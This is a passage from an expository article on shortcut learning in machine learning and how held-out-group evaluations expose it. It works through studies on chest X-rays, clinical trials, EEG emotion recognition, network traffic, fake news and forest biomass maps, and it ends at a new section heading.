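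The pattern concerns the ranking of models, so every model may lose 20 points on the new data and still lie on the line, provided the best model on the old data remains the best on the new. If developers could count on this, they could choose between models using an ordinary random split and would need left-out groups only to measure how far accuracy falls.

Many researchers took the rising line as a sign that harmful shortcuts were rare, because relying more on such a shortcut should raise a model's accuracy on familiar data and lower it on new data.

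Miller and colleagues had found the correlation weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, the WILDS collection of tissue slides from five hospitals. They also found that on wildlife photographs from WILDS, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Predicting a network's accuracy at a new camera from its accuracy at old ones therefore requires knowing whether it was pretrained.

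Teney and colleagues objected in 2023 that researchers had compared too narrow a set of models, which might all rely on a shortcut to a similar degree.

On Camelyon17, the correlation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the left-out hospital varies with the models and the hospital. Miller and colleagues found a weak correlation, and Teney and colleagues used the dataset as an example of a negative one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 944 networks of their own and measured correlations of 0.99 at one left-out hospital and 0.80 at another. A positive correlation in one set of networks is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains no harmful shortcut.

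### Which benchmarks can test for shortcuts

In a 2025 audit, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues counted it against a benchmark if models with higher accuracy on the training domains also tended to have higher accuracy on the held-out domains. They examined leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found this correlation in most of them.

In the later study, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured how strong the pattern is on the groups that researchers usually leave out. The correlation was 0.81 for the sketches in PACS, 0.95 for the LabelMe photographs in VLCS and 0.89 for one of the cameras in Terra Incognita. By the audit's criterion, none of these groups can test for shortcuts when scored as a whole, and neither can the two Camelyon17 hospitals. Colored MNIST can if the reversed group is left out, because its makers built in the reversal.

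The evidence from Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments on news sites that WILDS also uses, is less clear. Stanford HAI reports that the audit found spurious correlations to be a concern there too, but in the later study, comments from one left-out demographic category gave a correlation of 0.98. Whether the dataset can expose a shortcut may well depend on which category is left out.

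For new benchmarks, the audit recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which changes who comes to hospital and how staff take X-rays but not what a collapsed lung looks like. Shortcuts that depend on the old routine may then fail while core features keep working.

Another recommendation is to avoid averaging over datasets, because an average can hide opposite effects. In DomainBed, when settings were chosen using images from the test group (oracle selection), invariant risk minimisation averaged 69.2% and ordinary training 68.9%. But invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% against 58.5% on Colored MNIST, the one dataset with a known reversal, and averaged 1.8 points less than ordinary training on the other six. When settings were chosen using held-out images from the training groups instead, the advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared, with invariant risk minimisation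 at 51.8% and ordinary training at 52.0%.

### Searching for failures inside a left-out group

A dataset that fails the audit as a whole may still contain images that expose a shortcut. OODSelect, the method that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used to find the contrary subset of chest X-rays, looks for such images automatically:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the training groups. The number ranged from 710 to 4,200 per dataset, with architectures from older convolutional networks to vision transformers.
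2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the training groups.
3. Record, for every model and every image in the left-out group, whether the model classified the image correctly.
4. Fix a subset size S and give each left-out image a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise

   corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − sum of the weights)².

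6. Repeat with other values of S.

The second term in step 5 keeps the size of the selection close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The accuracies are first transformed by the function Φ⁻¹ from the definition of accuracy on the line.

The selection uses only 60% of the models. Another 20% are used to choose the best search configuration, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%. For the X-rays, that means about 1,080 models for selection and 360 for the final measurement.

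For the Terra Incognita camera, the headline correlation is 0.89 on all 6,122 photographs and −0.77 on a selection of 1,000. The table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count as negative in each left-out set. Its figures come from their detailed results, which sometimes differ from the headline ones. For the 55,000 X-rays, for example, the correlation is −0.46 instead of −0.60. The Pearson correlation is the ordinary kind. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

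| Left-out set | Pearson, all examples | Largest negative subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
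| Terra Incognita, one camera | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray result is solid even though the figure for 55,000 images is unreliable. With 50,000 images, still 70% of the collection, the correlations are −0.83 and −0.87. The Civil Comments result is also strong on both measures. At hospital 5 the two measures have opposite signs, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative Pearson value. The wildlife figure of −0.77 has the same weakness, since the Spearman correlation on those 1,000 photographs is only −0.22. The larger selection of 1,500 is better evidence for that camera because its Spearman correlation is −0.54, although its Pearson correlation is weaker.

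There is little to report for the sketches in PACS. The conference version's abstract says the upward line can be an artefact of aggregation, where an earlier version used "often". The more cautious wording fits the table better.

### Would a search always find such images?

Measuring the correlation on separate models guards against chance, since a search through 71,433 images could find some that break a pattern even if no shortcut exists. The search also does not always succeed, and on PACS it found almost nothing.

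The final measurement uses new models but the same images as the earlier steps. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern holds for these images, but not how to recognise similar images at another hospital.

In-distribution accuracy and accuracy on a subset can be negatively correlated even if better models do better on most of the subset's images. Leaving aside the transformation Φ⁻¹, the covariance between the two accuracies is the average of the covariances for the individual images. Suppose that, out of 100 images, 30 have a covariance of −1 in some unit because better models get them wrong more often, 47 have a covariance of +0.5, and 23 have a covariance of +3. The covariances of the first 77 images add up to −6.5, so the correlation on them is negative, although better models do better on 47 of them. The total for all 100 images is +62.5. Likewise, the 55,000 X-rays can have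 a negative correlation even if better models tend to miss only a minority of them. The search does establish that the subset contains some images that better models tend to miss, and that their negative covariances outweigh the positive ones.

These images need not involve a shortcut. Mislabeled X-rays would have the same effect, since a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong for it. As a control, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report a near-zero correlation on the images that models most often got wrong, but this control is weak for small selections. The correlation for the 1,000 hardest X-rays is 0.00, as expected if practically every model got all of them wrong, because accuracies that do not vary cannot correlate with anything. For the 7,500 hardest it is −0.44, so difficulty or bad labels may explain part of the pattern. They can hardly explain all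 of it, because the correlation is +0.80 for the 50,000 hardest X-rays and −0.83 for the 50,000 that OODSelect picked.

Another experiment in the same paper helps test whether wrong labels explain the inverse pattern, although it had a different purpose. It used vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description without training on the task. The models that were more accurate on the training collections also tended to be more accurate on the selected images, with correlations of 0.94 for the X-rays and 0.84 for the wildlife camera. Wrong labels should have hurt the better vision-language models as well, so the inverse pattern seems to depend on what the other networks learned from their training groups, as one would expect of a shortcut. The evidence is not conclusive, because the vision-language models may have been trained on these public datasets.

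Unfamiliar content might also cause the inverse pattern. To check this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the images furthest from the training images, as measured by the image model CLIP. These selections often had positive correlations, so looking unusual is not enough to produce the inverse pattern. For the X-rays, the search had not simply picked out one of the two classes, since 39% of images in the subset had no finding, compared with 38% overall.

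The shortcuts remain mostly unknown. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images include half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures taken at night, while those left out include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, so the networks may have relied on daylight. In the X-rays, the models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and on patients with a widened central chest. The selected X-rays also differed from the rest in how often they showed support devices, a category that includes chest drains. The team asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the answers (frost, motion blur, extreme weather) were inconsistent.

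If a correlation raises a model's overall score on the left-out hospital, a hospital with the same mix of patients would make fewer errors with that model. So one can also argue that the correlation should not count as spurious there. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the overall score doesn't show who bears the errors. For example, a link between gender and occupation may hold in both the training and the test data. A recommendation system that uses it will then look accurate while it fails people who do not fit the pattern.

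### When pretraining makes a left-out group familiar

Nearly all the networks in these benchmarks start from pretrained weights, usually from ImageNet. Leaving out a group removes its images from fine-tuning but doesn't change the pretraining data. If that data contained similar images with similar labels, the held-out group is not new to the network.

Yu and colleagues criticize DomainBed in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024). The usual definition of domain generalization requires that the test group be unseen, but it does not mention pretrained weights. They argue that supervised pretraining on ImageNet leaks information about the test data, and they find the leak most evident when the left-out group resembles ImageNet. They recommend training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several left-out groups at once, partly because choosing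 settings with the test group also leaks information.

DomainBed's results for PACS fit this account. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out the photographs and trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training gave 97.8% accuracy on the photographs. When they left out the sketches instead, accuracy on the sketches was 79.1%. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs, so it had in effect already trained on the group that it did best on. Photographs may also just be easier to recognise than sketches, and we cannot tell the explanations apart from these two scores. Training the same network from scratch would help to separate them, but accuracy would fall on every group, so one would have to compare the sizes of the falls.

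Pretraining can also hide a shortcut. A pretrained network may already recognize dogs in most settings and so rely less on the background. Its good score on a left-out group of ordinary photographs will probably hold for other ordinary photographs, but it is weak evidence about a group that the pretraining data did not cover, such as infrared pictures from a new camera. A developer can check for this by scoring the pretrained model on the left-out images before any training on the task. If it already does well on most of them, the score on the remaining images is more informative.

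The problem grows with the size of the pretraining data. Researchers know roughly what ImageNet contains, but they often cannot tell whether the web images used to train a vision-language model included a public test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore did not treat the good results of such models as a sign of robustness.

### Causal features and new domains

If shortcuts were a common cause of failure in new groups, using only features that cause the outcome might prevent it, since causal relations tend to survive changes elsewhere in the system. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on data in tables, where each feature is a separate column and a researcher can choose which to include. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. For each task,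 they selected the features that have a causal influence on the outcome, trained models with and without the remaining features, and tested them both in the training domain and in others.

The models with all the features performed best every time, in both the new domains and the old ones. Special methods for learning causal relations did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms meant to discover the causal features from the data either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result, and found it stable.

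Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, accept these results but dispute what they imply about causality. They examined the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage: income, public health insurance and voting. Many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, had very different relations to the outcome in different domains. A causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so either the labels were wrong or some unmeasured factor was affecting the relation. Many non-causal features had nearly the same relation to the outcome everywhere. Given Nastl and Hardt's checks, wrong labels are unlikely to fully explain the result, but the stable non-causal features would be enough to explain it.

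To illustrate the point, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test data, a linear regression on all the features did better than one on x alone. With s at −1, so that the non-causal relations reversed, it did worse.

If the features are independent with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and there is plenty of training data, the equation gives each regression's mean squared error in the new domain. The regression on all features uses coefficients that are correct for s = 1, so its error is (1 − s)²|b|² plus the noise variance. The regression on x alone leaves out r, so its error is s²|b|² plus the same noise variance. The two errors are equal at s = ½, so dropping the non-causal features lowers the error only if their relation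 to the outcome loses more than half its strength in the new domain.

A feature can also be non-causal and still be a core feature. A cough does not cause pneumonia, but it is evidence of pneumonia at every hospital, and a model that used only causes would have to ignore it. Nastl and Hardt's result is a good reason to keep such features when the new domains will resemble the ones in their tables. It isn't evidence about domains where a non-causal relation reverses, because their tables contain few or no such cases.

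## Re-analyses by patient, hospital, stimulus and network

Outside the benchmarks, researchers have rerun tasks with published scores, splitting the data by person, hospital, clinical trial, video or computer instead. The score usually falls. The size of the drop depends on the kind of group left out, because leaving out a group disables only the shortcuts tied to that kind of group.

### Splitting by record or by person

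A phone or wearable sensor yields hundreds of records per person. Record-wise cross-validation splits these records at random, while subject-wise cross-validation keeps each person's records together. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that slow walkers are ill is right about half the time for a new person. But with ten records per person and a record-wise split, the model has seen nine other records from the person it is tested on. It learns that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and it scores 100%.

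Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and 28 had used record-wise splits. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the papers that split by person. The papers studied different tasks, so the difference is only a rough measure of the split's effect.

They compared the two splits on phone recordings of 30 people who each sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. With record-wise splits, a classifier's error in naming the activity was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. With subject-wise splits, it was 27% for two people and about 7% for 30. The shortcut in the walking example can't explain this gap, because everyone did all six activities, so recognising the person gives almost no information about the activity. More likely, the model in the subject-wise split had no examples of how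 the new person moves, while in the record-wise split it had near-copies of the test records from the same walk.

Max Little, who had reviewed the paper, made a similar objection in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), an exchange between the reviewers and the authors. In data from people with Parkinson's disease, Little found that one measurement was distributed differently in each person than in the rest of the group. Leaving a person out may then remove part of the pattern the model needs, which raises the error even if the model uses no shortcut. Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool will only be used on new people, and that with record-wise splits one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease in a small study from the length of people's noses. The subject-wise score is therefore the better forecast for new patients, but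 the gap between it and the record-wise score does not by itself explain why a model does worse on them.

Little also pointed out that splitting by person won't fix other confounds. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than all the patients, a model that detects age will do well on new volunteers too, and readers may trust the result because the researchers split by person. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, gave an example from brain imaging, where older people move more in the scanner and this affects the images. One team therefore tested its age-prediction model on people selected to make age and movement uncorrelated. Varoquaux added that the split should follow the intended use. To test a tool that forecasts the course of a known patient's illness, researchers should leave out later records rather than whole patients.

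### Hospitals

A split by patient still leaves every hospital in both the training and the test data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied how a network can exploit this overlap. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They then tested the networks on other patients from the same institutions and on patients from Indiana. The table shows the AUROCs for pneumonia.

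| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

It is tempting to compare 0.931 with 0.815 and conclude that the network trained on both sources does much worse at a new hospital. But 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, already gives a pooled AUROC of 0.861. Within the two sources the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, no better than in Indiana. So the pooled score was inflated, and there is no sign that the network got worse at the new hospital. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

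In the table, adding Mount Sinai's own images to the training data raised the score there from 0.695 to 0.805, a held-out gap of 0.110. The gap for NIH was 0.016. Neither gap measures only the effect of a shortcut, because the network trained on both sources also had more images. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because they included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

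A separate experiment gives better evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues first showed that a network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source, so the network didn't need the metal token in the corner. They then drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the two sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The number of cases hadn't changed, so the network must have gained most of the extra 0.16 by recognising the hospital. The lower score in Indiana fits this explanation, but the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

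A network can also use the hospital department as a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). A network that relies on this shortcut will still do well on left-out patients, but it will do worse on a left-out hospital if that hospital distributes its machines differently. However, staff in most places use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so a network that treats a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia could pass the test at every hospital.

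A score can also drop without any change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.67 for a COVID-19 classifier tested on two sets of X-rays from one institution. The second set covered almost a year more of the pandemic. Had it come from another hospital, the difference would have looked like a hospital effect.

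Some recent imaging studies instead vary a suspected shortcut feature directly, as in the 2026 experiment with chest drains. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tests networks that detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. How much the networks relied on shortcuts depended on how strongly sex and fluid were linked in the training data. The best remedy was to show the network rare combinations of the two more often and also train it to store information about the shortcut separately from information about the disease. Medical imaging therefore still has the problem that Zech and colleagues described, and leaving out a hospital finds only part of it, as the X-ray subsets inside a well-scoring left-out collection also showed.

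### Clinical trials

A model can also score badly on a left-out group because it has learned very little. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve on antipsychotic drugs. Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* gives the details. They used five trials with 1,513 patients and more than 200 variables. Models trained on one trial were 66–77% accurate on that trial and no better than chance on the others. Models trained on four trials were about 54% accurate on the fifth. Chekroud attributed this to the models picking up idiosyncrasies of small datasets.

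That comparison doesn't give a held-out gap, because the high figures seem to describe how well the models fitted their own training population. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, worked out what random splits would have given. They pooled 18 trials, including the original five, and drew random training sets of the same sizes as in the original study, so patients from one trial could be in both the training and test sets. With 33 variables, balanced accuracy was 0.58 for one type of model and 0.61 for another. When they added columns of random numbers to match the original study's number of variables, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.53, which is what Chekroud and colleagues had found when they left out whole trials.

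The real held-out gap may therefore have been close to zero. Too many useless variables and too few patients would be enough to explain the poor scores, but this doesn't prove they were the cause, since the original variables were not random numbers. When Hieronymus and colleagues left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the scores were within the range expected from random splits. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) also reports models that transferred between two groups of patients, predicting remission with a balanced accuracy of 64–66% in the other group and 62–69% within each group. Some of this success may be trivial, because patients with mild symptoms at the start are already close to the threshold for remission, as Hieronymus and colleagues note about their own models.

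### People and videos

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a common type of emotion-recognition experiment, people watch video clips, and each recording is labelled with the emotion the researchers assigned to the clip. Two systems published in 2025 reached 92% and 98% accuracy on one such dataset, SEED. Researchers in this field often test on people left out of training, so a model gains nothing from recognising a person. But those people watch the same clips as everyone else, so a model that recognises a clip can predict its label without detecting the person's emotion.

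*How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) tested three published systems, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST, on two datasets. In SEED, 15 people watched 15 clips, and in FACED, 123 people watched 28. Each system has an encoder, which turns a second of EEG into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which assigns an emotion to that list. All three encoders learn to produce similar lists for different people who watch the same clip.

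A linear classifier (a probe) trained on the encoder's output correctly identified the clip for 25–59% of the recordings from new people, which is 6 to 15 times chance. Information about the emotion alone would also help narrow down the clip, so Xu and Plataniotis added a second check. They sorted the clips into artificial categories that each contained one clip of every emotion, so that emotion could not distinguish the categories. Classifiers tested on new people were still 6 to 47 points more accurate on clips from the training data than on new clips. The encoders' output therefore contains information about individual clips that generalizes across people.

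To find out whether the emotion classifiers use this information, they held out people and clips together:

1. Divide the people into blocks, and the clips into blocks.
2. Set aside one block of people and one block of clips. Train the classifier on the other people watching the other clips.
3. Test it on the people set aside while they watch clips from the training data. This gives the matched score.
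4. Test it on the same people while they watch the clips set aside. This gives the joint score.
5. Repeat this for every pairing of a block of people with a block of clips, and subtract the average joint score from the average matched score.

Both scores are measured on new people, using models trained on the same amount of data, so the main difference is whether the test clips also appeared in the training data. The table shows balanced accuracy for telling positive from negative emotions on FACED, where chance is 50%.

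| System | Matched | Joint | Matched, shuffled labels | Joint, shuffled labels | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 17.9 |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 55.4% | 58.4% | 5.4 |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 60.1% | 26.1 |

The shuffled labels are a control. They leave nothing to learn, so the systems should score 50%, but they score up to 62% because their released code uses the test data to choose when to stop training. This raises scores more in the joint test, where the test set is smaller. Xu and Plataniotis therefore subtract the drop with shuffled labels from the drop with real ones. For CLISA, the result is 11.5 − (−6.4) = 17.9 points.

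The correction assumes that this selection inflates scores equally with real and shuffled labels, which may not be true. But all three systems did worse on new clips even without the correction. On those clips, CLISA and DAEST scored about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, so this test gives little evidence that they recognise emotions. MSHCL scored about 16 points above its shuffled-label control.

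MSHCL also shows that a classifier need not use all the information its encoder captures. In the test with artificial categories, MSHCL's advantage on familiar clips was 24 points, almost the same as DAEST's 25. Yet its emotion classifier lost only 5 points on new clips, while DAEST's lost 26.

With all nine emotions in FACED, the corrected drops were 26 points for CLISA, 2 for MSHCL and 44 for DAEST. On SEED, they were about 12 points for CLISA and DAEST. MSHCL is omitted because the rerun reached only 48% accuracy, against a published 89%. Xu and Plataniotis call the drops a lower bound on memorisation because the encoders had trained on every clip, including those held out from the classifier. But a new clip may evoke the same emotion differently, which would lower accuracy even for a classifier that used no shortcut. The 44-point drop is especially hard to interpret because each joint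 test with nine emotions contained only the three emotions that had lost training clips.

### Crossed groupings

People and clips are crossed groupings, because every person watches every clip. Leaving out a person therefore keeps all the clips in the training data. Patients and hospitals are usually nested. If each patient goes to one hospital, leaving out the hospital also leaves out its patients, so a single split is enough. With crossed groupings, researchers have to leave out both if the model will be used on new people watching new clips.

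This uses up data quickly. With P blocks of people and V blocks of clips, all of equal size, there are PV models to train. Each is trained on a fraction (1 − 1/P)(1 − 1/V) of the recordings, and its joint test uses 1/(PV) of them. Five blocks of each kind therefore require 25 models, each trained on 64% of the data and tested on 4%. The other 32% must stay out of training but can still be used for testing. Half of it shows new people watching familiar clips, and half shows familiar people watching new clips, so scoring the halves separately shows how much performance drops with a new person and how much with a new clip.

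The 25 joint scores are not independent, because each block of people and each block of clips contributes to five of them. In a study with 15 clips, the sample of clips is small even if many people watch them.

### Computers on a network

Network traffic can be grouped in many ways. Encrypted-traffic classifiers predict which application or malicious program produced the data, without decrypting it. The data travel in packets, each carrying the addresses of the computers at both ends, and the packets of one connection form a flow. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to split such data.

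If researchers assign packets to training and test sets at random, packets from the same flow end up in both. With all packets included, this raised accuracy by 17.8 points on the ISCXVPN dataset and by 4.3 points on USTC-TFC, compared with keeping each flow in one set. With one packet per flow, the difference was close to zero, as expected, because no flow could be split.

Keeping each flow in a single set can still leave flows from the same computer in both the training and test sets. The table shows the macro-F1 scores when Yu and colleagues also kept together all flows that the same computer had started. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual classes.

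| Classifier | ISCXVPN, random flows | ISCXVPN, new computers | USTC-TFC, random flows | USTC-TFC, new computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.2% | 18.9% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% | 98.7% | 75.4% |

On the ISCXVPN dataset, the pretrained model YaTC beats a simple linear classifier by 28 points when flows are split at random, but by only 4 points when the test computers are absent from the training data. Most of its advantage therefore depends on having seen the computers before.

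In another experiment, they varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and the test data. Raising the share from none to all increased accuracy by 32–33 points, but by only about 8 points after they masked the addresses and other identifiers. The classifiers had evidently used the identifiers to recognise computers, and the remaining increase may come from other behaviour of the same machines.

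One could also test whether a model relies on addresses by erasing them from the test data alone. On USTC-TFC, this lowered YaTC's score from 99.4% to 88.4%. But when Yu and colleagues erased the addresses from the training data too, the score returned to 99.5%. At least part of the 11-point drop may therefore have come from the unfamiliar input format. The retrained model may still use shortcuts, though, by relying on other features that identify the same computers. Traffic data contain many such substitutes. On ISCXVPN, the destination port (a number that directs a packet to a program) scored 48 points lower as the sole predictor when flows were kept together, yet removing it from the full set of features lowered the score by only 0.1 points.

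### When group and label coincide

Leaving out a group is impossible if all the examples with one label come from that group. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* audits a widely used fake-news collection with this problem. The collection's 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from other outlets, so without Reuters the training data would contain no real articles.

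The audit first tried simpler remedies. A classifier given only each article's topic category got every label right, because real and fake articles have different categories. Removing the categories, the Reuters tags and the duplicate articles lowered the F1 score of a text-only linear classifier only to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words left it at 0.926. The remaining signal is house style, which runs through the whole text.

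Splitting the articles by date or topic did not isolate the publisher, because the real test articles still came from Reuters and recognising Reuters still worked. With the date split, the best linear model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. With the topic split, it fell to 0.948, and the average precision of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fell from 1.000 to 0.871.

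The models finally failed on LIAR, a set of political statements rated by fact-checkers, where their AUROCs were 0.54–0.57. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because a classifier without one might not have done much better. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while the articles average 415, and it is often impossible to tell from the wording alone whether a short claim is true.

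A rule that recognises true articles and a rule that recognises Reuters give the same answer for every article in the collection, so they get the same score however one splits the data. Early COVID-19 classifiers had a similar problem. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2021) points out that most published papers took their non-COVID-19 images from a collection of x-rays of children aged one to five. When the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could separate the two classes by age.

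Researchers can spot this by counting the examples for each combination of group and label. The possible remedies depend on which combinations are missing.

- **Every group has both labels, but in different proportions.** They can equalise the proportions, as Zech and colleagues did, or compute the AUROC within each group, where the group's identity is no help.
- **Each group has one label, but each label has several groups.** They can leave out one group of each label at a time. The EEG test was possible because each emotion had several clips, and the same approach can work for attack detectors trained on datasets that are all malicious or all harmless. It exposes features of a single group, but not features that all the groups with one label share.
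- **One label has only one group.** Reweighting can't help, because there is nothing to give more weight to. Researchers need new data in which the label varies within a group.

For fake news, the audit suggests collecting articles that a single outlet later retracted or corrected. On a test set of accurate and retracted Reuters articles, a model that only recognises Reuters would have an AUROC of about 0.5. One hundred articles of each kind would be enough to easily detect a true AUROC of 0.65, since the standard error at chance would be about 0.04. The researchers would first have to remove the correction notices, which a model could otherwise use as a shortcut.

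## Ecological maps and materials

Places on a map and chemical compounds don't come in ready-made groups, as data from patients and hospitals do, so ecologists and materials scientists have to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Some ecologists object that leaving out whole areas makes maps look much worse than they are. Some materials scientists worry instead that leaving out a whole class of materials is often too easy a test.

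### Nearby places and spatial blocks

To map forest biomass, an ecologist measures trees at some sites, trains a model to predict biomass from satellite images and climate data, and applies the model to every square kilometre of the region. Two sites a kilometre apart usually have similar soil, rainfall and trees, a resemblance ecologists call spatial autocorrelation. In a random split, most test sites are close to a training site, so a model can score well by reproducing the biomass measured at nearby training sites.

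Blocked cross-validation makes this harder by dividing the map into blocks and leaving out whole blocks at a time. It is leave-one-group-out with areas as the groups. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, reviewed the ecological literature on these methods and added simulations and case studies. They recommend blocking wherever the examples depend on each other, even if the model's errors show no remaining correlation. In their tests, blocking was almost always more appropriate than random splitting for predicting to new data or conditions. The later dispute is about whether making a map involves that kind of prediction.

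### Forest biomass in central Africa

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) investigated how two well-known maps of tropical forest biomass could have good validation scores but show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. They built a similar model from forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries. After filtering, they had 28,225 one-kilometre squares with known biomass. They trained a random forest on nine satellite variables and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil.

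The squares were first split at random into ten folds, then into 44 spatial clusters up to 150 km across. Here R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

With whole clusters left out, the model was barely better than a constant guess.

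Held-out clusters still border training clusters, so Ploton and colleagues also tested the model on one square at a time after removing all training squares within a chosen radius. When no squares were removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 at a radius of 50 km and to almost zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was correlated over distances up to about 120 km.

Removing the training data around a test square may also remove the only examples of its climate or terrain, and the model would then fail because the conditions are unfamiliar. To limit this, the researchers used only test squares whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data even at the largest radius. Test squares could still combine familiar values in new ways, but this check makes unfamiliar conditions a less likely explanation for failure than in most of the hospital studies.

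Two further experiments suggest that the model used location as a shortcut. A random forest given only the geographic coordinates did about as well as the full model at every radius. The satellite and environmental variables could also predict a square's coordinates to within about 25 km. The full model could therefore infer a square's approximate location and predict the biomass measured nearby, much as a network can identify a hospital and predict its rate of pneumonia. Ploton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a published world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms). The map's reported R² with random folds was 0.86, and coordinates alone gave 0.80.

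Location is a shortcut only for some uses of the model. The biomass of neighbouring sites is good evidence for filling a small gap between measured sites, but it is useless for predicting biomass in a forest 200 km from the nearest one.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

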